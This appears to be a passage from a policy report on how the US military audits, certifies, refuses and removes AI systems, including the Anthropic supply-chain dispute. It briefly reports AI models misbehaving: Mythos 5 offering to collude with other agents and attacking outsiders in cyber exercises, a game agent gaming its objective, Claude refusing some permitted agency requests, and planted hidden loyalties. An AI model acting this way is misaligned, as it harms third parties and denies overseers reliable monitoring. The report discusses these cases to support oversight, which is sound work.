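All these testers examine a finished model. An auditor could instead check how the vendor made it. CNAS points to cryptographic techniques that let third parties verify developers' claims about how they trained a model.

In a simple version, the vendor divides training into segments and saves a copy of the model at the end of each. It also records a cryptographic fingerprint of every saved copy and every batch of data. This short code changes if anyone alters the file, so the vendor can't secretly substitute different data later. An auditor picks some segments at random, reruns them, and compares the results with the saved copies. Different chips can give slightly different results, so the auditor has to allow a small margin.

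Suppose the run has *N* segments, the vendor lied about *m* of them, and the auditor reruns *k*. If *m* is small compared with *N*, the chance of missing every false segment is roughly

(1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If a training run has 1,000 segments and the vendor falsified ten, an auditor who reruns 50 has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. To cut that chance to 5%, the auditor would have to rerun about 260 segments, roughly a quarter of the training run. If the vendor falsified only one segment, the auditor would have to rerun 950 to reach the same 5%. Checking a frontier model this way would be extremely expensive.

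A perfect match would prove only that the vendor had described its training truthfully. Honest training can still produce a faulty system, as it did with the game-playing agent that ran past its coin. A poisoned document that the vendor collected by accident would also pass, because it would be in the declared data. The method is better suited to detecting a hidden loyalty, since whoever planted it probably used data they would rather not declare.

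Vendors will also object to showing an auditor their data, which is among their most valuable property. CNAS considers this the harder technical problem, because a proof has to protect the vendor's secrets while revealing the properties that bear on trust. It wants the government to fund the research. A purchasing office probably could not demand a full proof for a frontier model today. But recording fingerprints takes little work, so the office could require the vendor to do that now and keep the underlying files for a later audit.

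### Asking a second model

CNAS suggests that agencies using AI in sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers. One company's model could then check the output of the other's, attack that model in tests or flag unusual behaviour. The department has several suppliers to choose from. Vincent reports that in May it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put frontier AI on its classified networks.

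For the convoy agent, a second model could read the same data and list the dangers on each road. Suppose that each of 10,000 missions contains one danger and that each model overlooks it 2% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both models will miss the danger in only four missions. But models that learned from similar text and maps may overlook the same dangers. If the second model misses half of the dangers that the first one misses, both will fail in 100 missions. Before it buys, the purchasing office can measure this overlap by planting dangers and counting how many both models miss.

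CNAS adds that the checking model must be nearly as capable as the model it checks to understand what it is examining. The two models should also have no way to communicate, because Mythos 5 has offered to work with other agents, which would be bad behavior in an auditor.

### Certification before award

*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from the advocacy group ARI, proposes requiring vendors to produce evidence earlier. Congress would require an AI system to meet standards of privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before its vendor could win a contract. The vendor would also have to deliver a defence version of the model card, a document much like a system card. This version would identify gaps in the training data, the conditions under which the model was validated, and the ways it failed in tests. ARI's most useful addition is a list of uses for which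 the system is not certified.

ARI gives the example of Maven, whose image-recognition software had learned mainly from the war in Afghanistan. When the United States used it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it performed poorly until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine. Nothing had gone wrong with the software since its delivery. A card that listed Eastern Europe as an untested region would have warned users before they relied on it.

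The obvious objection to this requirement is that it would slow adoption, and the department wants to adopt AI at "wartime speed". ARI replies that brittleness and opacity are design problems, which operators can do little to fix once they have the system. This argument is persuasive for a targeting system but less so for a chatbot that drafts memos, so the requirement should probably depend on how the system is used.

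ARI names no certifying body and sets no passing scores. If vendors fill in their own cards, the buyer is still relying on the vendor's word, though a contract could at least treat a false card as a nonconforming delivery. A standard for explainability would be especially hard to set. ARI describes neural networks as opaque to their designers, so a strict standard might exclude every frontier model and a loose one might exclude none. A certificate would cover only the version the certifier examined.

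CNAS notes that Congress, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, required the Department of Defense to develop standard ways to assess AI models. The act also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them, including commercial models for classified systems.

### What thirteen purchases showed

Contracts can include any of these protections, but buyers have often left out simpler ones. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Four of the purchases were military: an Air Force chatbot, an Army targeting aid, an Army project that provides AI infrastructure and testing, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's part of Maven. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they do not show how common each problem is.

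A right to return a model depends on contract terms that define how well it must perform, and Maven's early contracts had none. A vendor could presumably deliver a disappointing model and still conform to its contract. Officials told GAO that the department first funded the programme without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for the work due each week. The officials have since added more detailed requirements and are writing performance measures before they award the next contracts.

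Data rights also caused trouble for Maven, whose lawyers, managers and contracting staff held a two-day summit on them and on intellectual property. Officials still wanted more training on the clauses afterwards. Later Maven contracts have more specific terms on who owns the data. Officials on some of the more established programmes told GAO that the government should care more about owning data than about owning algorithms. A buyer that owns its labelled images can use them to test a rival's model, which makes it easier to reject the first vendor's.

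The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assessed disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the results with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights to do so at the start. A military office that made the same mistake might be unable to give an AI agent's logs to an independent evaluator.

Maven's record on testing is better. Its officials gave small contracts to several AI vendors and tried their products before committing to larger purchases. They could then turn down a weak product cheaply, without proving a breach. FEMA had less success with a tool for planning for natural disasters. It used an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

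In its guidance on buying AI, the White House budget office tells agencies to use test data that the vendor cannot see and that closely resembles the data in actual use. Agencies still have to devise the tests. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had difficulty choosing suitable methods, and NIST officials said well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist. A vendor's claim that its model has "passed testing" therefore means little until the buyer knows which test it was.

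The clearest refusal among the four military cases was about money. The Army rejected a proposal to charge about $300,000 per vehicle per year for the targeting aid, which is meant for the XM-30 infantry combat vehicle. That would have come to more than $500 million a year across some 1,700 vehicles. A price is much easier to judge than a model's objectives, and the Army could refuse this one before it depended on the product.

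Buyers also failed to pass on what they learned. FEMA staff noticed that the damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but did not record this, and the agency extended its use of the vendor for another year. None of the four agencies required staff to collect such lessons systematically. The Department of Defense agreed to GAO's recommendation to collect them systematically and share them, including useful contract clauses, with other agencies.

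## Do defence buyers have the staff, time and will to refuse?

The Army could easily turn down an overpriced targeting aid that no unit was using yet. Refusal is much harder once a force has ordered hundreds of copies of a system or used it in war. No military is publicly known to have rejected an AI system for misalignment, so the closest precedents are weapons and vehicles with more ordinary faults.

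### What buyers did with four faulty systems

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. British investigators found that the system had mistaken the Tornado for a radar-homing missile. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot had run largely on automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had already performed badly in many exercises. The board recommended giving operators more control, and Patriot is still in service. The Army had nothing else that could protect its troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles.

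The F-35 fighter is the clearest recent case of a refusal at delivery. In July 2023 the Department of Defense stopped accepting new jets from Lockheed Martin because the software for their upgraded computers was unfinished. Lockheed kept building the jets and parked them. A year later the department began accepting them with a cut-down version of the software that was good enough for training but not for combat. The department withheld about $5 million per jet until Lockheed supplied the full software. An F-35A costs a little over $80 million, so Lockheed received about 94% of the price before the jet was ready for combat.

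Britain ordered 589 Ajax armoured vehicles from General Dynamics in 2014 for £5.5 billion. Noise and vibration harmed soldiers during trials, and in December 2020 the Ministry of Defence stopped paying, having already paid about £3.2 billion. It resumed payments in March 2023. In November 2025 ministers declared Ajax ready for operations. Within three weeks, about 30 soldiers fell ill on an exercise and the Army paused its use again.

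Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, one autonomous boat had stalled and another had struck it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing that vessel's captain into the water. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats, but the boat programme continued.

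The Navy could pause easily because the boats were still on trial, the sum was small, and several companies were competing to supply boats and software. The F-35's buyers could hold out for a year because they had hundreds of older F-35s to fly, but no other company could deliver the jet, and they eventually lowered the standard. Britain was in a weaker position to refuse Ajax because in March 2021, three months after it stopped paying for Ajax, it cancelled the upgrade of Warrior, an older armoured vehicle. It still held £2.3 billion of the contract price, but it eventually resumed payments. Withholding money seems to get a vendor to work on repairs more often than it ends a programme.

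The faults in all four systems showed up physically, as a wreck, a crashed computer or a sick soldier. A misaligned agent might give no such sign. Even a visible fault was not always enough to prompt action. Crews had seen Patriot's identification problem in exercises, and a 2023 review of Ajax by the barrister Clive Sheldon found that officials had given too little weight to warnings from government scientists and the soldiers running the trials. A buyer therefore also needs someone independent and senior enough to make officials take warnings seriously.

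### The office that checks the Pentagon's weapons

Congress created an independent weapons-testing office in 1983, after rifles had jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed its tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for it. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions and reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress. It doesn't sign contracts, but it documents faults, and a purchasing office can hardly refuse a weapon if nobody has done that.

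In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year and described the lost functions as redundant and not required by law, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 posts, but unevenly. GAO figures show the cyber unit back to nine of its ten posts, while the land warfare unit had five of 19. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate that handled emerging technologies, where one might have expected AI expertise to grow.

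The office's list of programmes to oversee shrank too, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or merging with others. Despite the shorter list, the workload nearly doubled, from about two programmes per authorised post before the cuts to almost four in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and that electronic warfare was a particular gap.

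The test office's coverage is thinnest for the department's fastest programmes. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a route for rapid prototyping and fielding that skips many of the usual steps. The law does not explicitly put these efforts under the office's oversight. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staff warned the services could use rapid routes to avoid the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires of major programmes.

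The reorganisation also lowered the rank of the people who would deliver bad news. The office's deputy directors used to be senior executives, similar in standing to a two-star general. Lower-ranking staff now do that work alongside their existing jobs, though the director told GAO that he was trying to create more senior posts for them. Staff at a lower rank may find it much harder to tell a general that a favoured programme doesn't work.

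GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. It identified no case where weapons had reached troops with such shortfalls, but this is only mild reassurance because undocumented faults are hard to identify.

Outsiders can now check less for themselves. By the end of July 2026 the office had taken all its public annual reports off its website, according to an August letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Senator Warren's office, 2026). A foreign ministry or a small purchasing office would have used those reports to find out how an American weapon had done in its trials. Warren and Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth for the analysis behind the removal and the staff cuts.

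Purchasing offices have lost people as well. Defense One (2026) reports that the department's civilian workforce fell by just over 10%, after about 110,000 people left and 30,000 joined. Most of the weapon programmes in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not refilling lost posts. These offices need staff to write the contract clauses that an AI agent might breach and to notice any breaches.

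### Ten AI projects

A more direct look at AI came on 14 October 2026 in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of how the department applies its "Responsible AI" policy. GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

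- Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service.

The first figure is less worrying than it sounds, because teams are supposed to identify risks. The four teams that had found none may be a greater worry, although some projects were at an early stage.

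The answers about requirements matter more for a right of return. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and cover topics such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. If a project leaves them out of its requirements, the contract will probably omit them too, and the buyer then has no ground for refusing a system that fails to meet them. These teams did not have to include them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets were in "a memo, right, at the end of the day", and not in a formal department instruction.

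The uncertainty over monitoring is just as much of a problem, because a buyer that stops monitoring a system after accepting it could miss the moment when its test results no longer apply. The other seven officials did expect continuous monitoring.

GAO did not choose the projects to represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so its findings predate Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which increased the pressure to move quickly.

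These teams had little help. A council that coordinates Responsible AI work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four parts of the department said it could have helped with problems they had in that period. It still has no charter that sets how often it meets. The division that runs the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest while the department was restructuring it. With 378 uses of AI, that is one person for every 126. The division mostly gives guidance and leaves the work to the services, so its staff do not have to examine every system, but three people could not answer many calls for help.

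Two survey comments in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) show what such calls might be about. An Air Force respondent complained that vendors' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms. A Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, where frontier models now run.

The department agreed to write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing, but had done neither by 22 October. Meanwhile, it has fewer ways to pass warnings between units. GAO had already found this weakness in its April review of AI purchases.

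### Thirty days to field a new model

Hegseth's January strategy set a pace that would strain a fully staffed test programme. The Department of War told its AI office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models "deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. In June the White House also called for new models to be in use within about a month.

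Taken literally, the strategy requires the department to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days, but it does not oblige any office to accept a faulty one. It does, however, make speed a buying criterion, and a company that wants to spend three months testing a military version before delivery will look worse on that criterion than a rival that ships at once.

Thirty days is enough time to run 30,000 simulated convoy missions, but the work people do is harder to speed up. If software flags 2% of the mission records as odd and a tester needs 20 minutes to read each one, the 600 flagged records will take 200 hours to read, or a week for five people.

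But the same model may behave differently in each role, so every serious use needs its own check. If 20 high-risk uses switched to a new model, testing them would take 4,000 hours, or a month's work for 25 people. That is more than half the number of people in the present test office, though the department could surely find 25 among its millions of staff. They would have to start again when the next model arrived.

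Other safeguards do not fit into the month. A month-long trial alongside human planners would use up the whole period, leaving no time to study the results, and freezing one version for six months would miss the target.

The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. The board could therefore waive a test that exists only in department policy, but not one that Congress has written into law. The reviews of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board may be able to waive them, although the directive has its own rule on waivers. A test in a signed contract has some protection, because a waiver inside the department would not by itself release the vendor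 from its promise, but officials could still decide not to insist on the test.

The board may affect officials' willingness to refuse a system more than their formal power to do so. In a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. An official who delays a popular model over a suspicious test result could reasonably fear becoming one of those people. The AI office must also report each month how fast the main projects are deploying. Under the strategy, the department will use measures of use and of effect on missions to decide what to fund and what to drop, but none of the measures named would give an official credit for a justified refusal.

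Part of the strategy would make refusal easier by requiring programme managers to use open designs with documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. A buyer with a ready replacement loses much less by rejecting the first product. The strategy also encourages small teams to compete, as the makers of the Navy's boats did.

### The case for speed

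Hegseth's central claim is that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The best argument for this starts with the department's record of delay. GAO, which tends to criticise rushed purchases, found in July 2026 that the department's major weapon programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A 12-year-old language model would be useless. If an enemy adopts better software in the meantime, soldiers will die because of a delay meant to protect them, and auditors will not attribute their deaths to overlong testing.

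While a military waits for a new system, it keeps using what it already has, which can also fail. Tired humans make mistakes, old databases list schools as military buildings, and last year's model may be worse than this year's. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyber exercises, Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did. An army that spent six months testing the successor would have kept using the more dangerous model in the meantime. Use in the field also reveals faults that laboratory tests miss, and a vendor that can release a correction within days limits the harm each fault does. Hegseth's strategy takes this approach, describing projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement".

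Whether the claim is true in a given case depends on four quantities. Let *D* be the harm that troops suffer while they wait for a test to finish, *p* the chance that the system has a serious fault, *q* the chance that the test finds it, and *H* the harm that the fault would do before anyone noticed it in service. Further testing is worth the delay if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *D*

Suppose the convoy agent saves two trucks a month compared with human planners, so delaying it for another month of tests would lose two trucks. The agent has a 5% chance of a serious fault, the tests would find that fault half the time, and the fault would destroy 40 trucks before anyone acted. On average the tests would save one truck (0.05 × 0.5 × 40), so Hegseth would be right to field the agent now. But if an enemy could exploit the fault to destroy 200 trucks in one night, the tests would save five trucks on average,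 and the army should wait.

Nobody has published these numbers for a real military model, so "speed wins" is a guess. That guess is reasonable for software that drafts memos, where a fault does little harm. It is much less safe for an agent that many units share, because an error in the model could affect all of them at once.

Under the formula, cutting testers also strengthens the argument for not testing. If the department loses skilled testers and the chance of finding the 200-truck fault falls from 50% to 10%, tests for it save only one truck on average. The delay then does more harm than the tests prevent, so skipping them looks sensible, although the agent is no safer than before.

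A newer model can also be worse than the one it replaces. In the same British exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attacked outsiders, but its successors sometimes did. A buyer that always installed the newest model would have replaced a bad model with a good one if it used Anthropic's models, and done the reverse if it used OpenAI's. The buyer can't tell which kind of update it is getting without a test.

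Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the case for speed. They think that many of the barriers were overdue for removal and that a military gains more from using AI widely than from having the best model first. But they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May, after the dispute with Anthropic, it increased the number of companies cleared to supply frontier AI for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators or lawyers. They also argue that rushing can be self-defeating, because when nobody has established how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. The department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, and by mid-August it had not commented on their progress.

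Testing also seems unlikely to be the main cause of delays in weapons programmes. GAO puts more of the blame on overly prescriptive requirements and on programmes that start before their technology is ready. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the rapid route with immature technology, and some of those that GAO reviewed are ending without anything that troops can use. The services have since begun their own reforms, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* warned on 3 December that these are at risk of missing their goals.

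Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." When an aircraft arrives late or over budget, the two risks are fairly separate, since the taxpayer bears the first and the pilot the second. They are much the same for a misaligned agent, because a fault that the purchasing office accepts to save a month reaches the operator.

### What Congress has ordered

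The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gives the department several duties that could restore some of this capacity. Section 1533 is the most useful to a buyer. It requires a team to assess AI models and write a department-wide framework covering performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A purchasing office could copy such standards into a contract instead of writing its own.

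The deadlines in the table come from summaries in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* and, for the later stages of section 1533, AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. AGORA also covers the other two sections in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*.

| Section | What the department must do | Deadline |
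|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Write a security policy for AI systems | Mid-June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report on threats and security measures | 31 August 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | June 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess major AI systems | 2028 |
| 1535 | Set up a committee on the long-term direction and risks of AI | 1 April 2026 |
| 1535 | Send the committee's report to Congress | 31 January 2027 |

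Four of these seven deadlines had passed by early December 2026, and there is little public evidence of whether the department met them. Parts of the work may be classified, particularly under section 1512, which covers security threats and so is relevant to tampering and planted triggers. The test office's record gives some reason for doubt, because Congress asked it to report on the effects of its reorganisation within 60 days of another law's enactment and it had not done so by May.

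Even if the department keeps to the schedule, it will assess systems long after buying them. The framework is due about 17 months after the strategy introduced the 30-day rule. In that time, a vendor that releases a new model every two months could put eight into service. The team then has until 2028 to assess the major systems, and it closes by 2030.

The act also places the team under the department's chief digital and AI officer. The January strategy requires the same officer to rank AI projects by speed and impact and to report monthly on how fast they deploy. One person can do both jobs, but an assessment that stops a popular model would worsen the officer's monthly figures. The test office, despite its losses, does report directly to Congress.

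Intelligence agencies have separate duties, according to Lawfare. Section 6603 requires them to set testing standards for common uses of AI, with stricter standards for riskier uses. Section 6602 requires each agency to track the safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness of the AI systems it buys or builds. Progress on these duties is even harder to follow from outside. Tracking lawfulness could protect citizens in a way that most of the Pentagon's measures do not, since intelligence agencies are among the most likely users of AI for surveillance.

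Congress has also tried to protect the testers' budget. Section 904 requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the test office to carry out its legal duties, and Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's findings show the department is not meeting that requirement. A House Armed Services Committee draft for 2027 has one section on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and another on a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

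## Can a military stop using an AI system it already depends on?

Between February and October 2026, the US Department of Defense removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from classified networks where it had relied on no other company's model. This is the most informative public case of a military leaving an AI supplier. The removal arose from a disagreement between the department and Anthropic over how the contract should let the department use Claude, not from a proven defect in the model.

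### The 2025 agreement and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department could also use Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic made for national security customers and supplied through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

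Anthropic's terms for defence users were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical way to hold the department to these two limits. It could not see what staff asked Claude Gov to do. A monitoring feature gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the feature could not block anything. If an agency had broken the terms by using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic might never have found out.

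At first the department did not treat the limits as a security problem. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its records identify no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's chat portal. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

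Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law does not address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

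Officials saw the limits as a claim to authority over military operations. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained that the two categories had large grey areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a company or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Michael later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. This was a fair objection, because a commander under attack can't wait for a vendor to answer the phone. But Anthropic was offering a way to get an exception, and without it the contract would have forbidden the use.

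At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. As Lin later pointed out, using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

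Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Department of Defense to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

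The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### A quarrel without a defect

None of this began with a failed test or an accident. Hegseth did not tell Anthropic at the February meeting that its models were unsafe. By August the department had begun checking its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended code, but it did not claim to have found any. The judges wrote in an April court order that a refusal by Anthropic prompted the designation, according to an extract on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

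The closest thing to a fault in the record involved a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the agency, which was using the public version and not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Oddly, the product's own maker criticised it. An arms company that warned of a barrel bursting with certain ammunition would expect thanks, and the army would then decide whether to take the risk. Anthropic wanted its warning to bind the buyer, and the department rejected that. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the department's position is that once the military buys a tool, its own standards and procedures determine how to use it. This principle is reasonable if the military can test the tool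 as well as its maker can, but with frontier models it often can't.

### Why two courts disagreed

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin heard the case about section 3252, a provision on military purchasing. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

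Judge Lin suspended the government's actions in late March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, so the department could keep removing Claude. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

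On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 covers sabotage and similar covert acts by an adversary, and Lin held that bargaining openly over a contract is not such an act. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

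In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute defends the government's position. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Lin did not dispute that the department may choose its vendors, and she found that it could have removed Claude using its ordinary purchasing powers and Anthropic's help.

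The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use was a national security risk covered by the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

When both judges in the majority heard the case in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those descriptions fit every frontier model, including the ones that replaced Claude. If unpredictability and distrust are enough, the department could exclude almost any AI vendor.

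The power to exclude a vendor might help a buyer with a misaligned system. Suppose a purchasing office suspected that its convoy agent had a hidden loyalty but could not prove that the agent breached the contract. The office would struggle to reject the agent as nonconforming, but the department might still be able to exclude the vendor. Exclusion would only end the relationship, though, and would not get the buyer a repaired product or a refund.

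The same power could make vendors more cautious about what they say. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling widens the conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The threat of refusal should encourage vendors to build models that people can control more easily, but this case has given them little reason to do so and has taught them to accept the department's terms.

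On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of former officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop.

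Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was open when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the court does not appear to have decided it by early December. For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands and Claude is shut out of the department's systems.

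### Seven months to leave

The department kept using Claude in the Iran campaign after the president's order, according to CBS News reporting cited in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said that just starting to move those operations to something else would take more than a month (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Some units moved sooner. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in the Maven targeting system (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

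Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its end-of-August target, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The exit took 220 days.

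Civilian agencies were much faster. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. Blocking a chat assistant is easy when staff can write their own memos for a while, but the military needed a replacement for Claude.

Michael attributed much of the difficulty to the classified networks. In Washington Technology's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*, he said these are heavily protected systems and "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily". In February, Google's and OpenAI's models were available only on unclassified systems. xAI had just agreed to put Grok on classified ones, but Axios' sources doubted that it would be an equal replacement for Claude.

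A replacement also needs security approval. Anthropic's facility clearance alone had taken 18 months, three times as long as the department allowed for the whole removal. The department could keep roughly to its schedule because it already had agreements with the makers of Claude's main rivals. A smaller country without a second vendor might have had to choose between keeping a bad system and having none.

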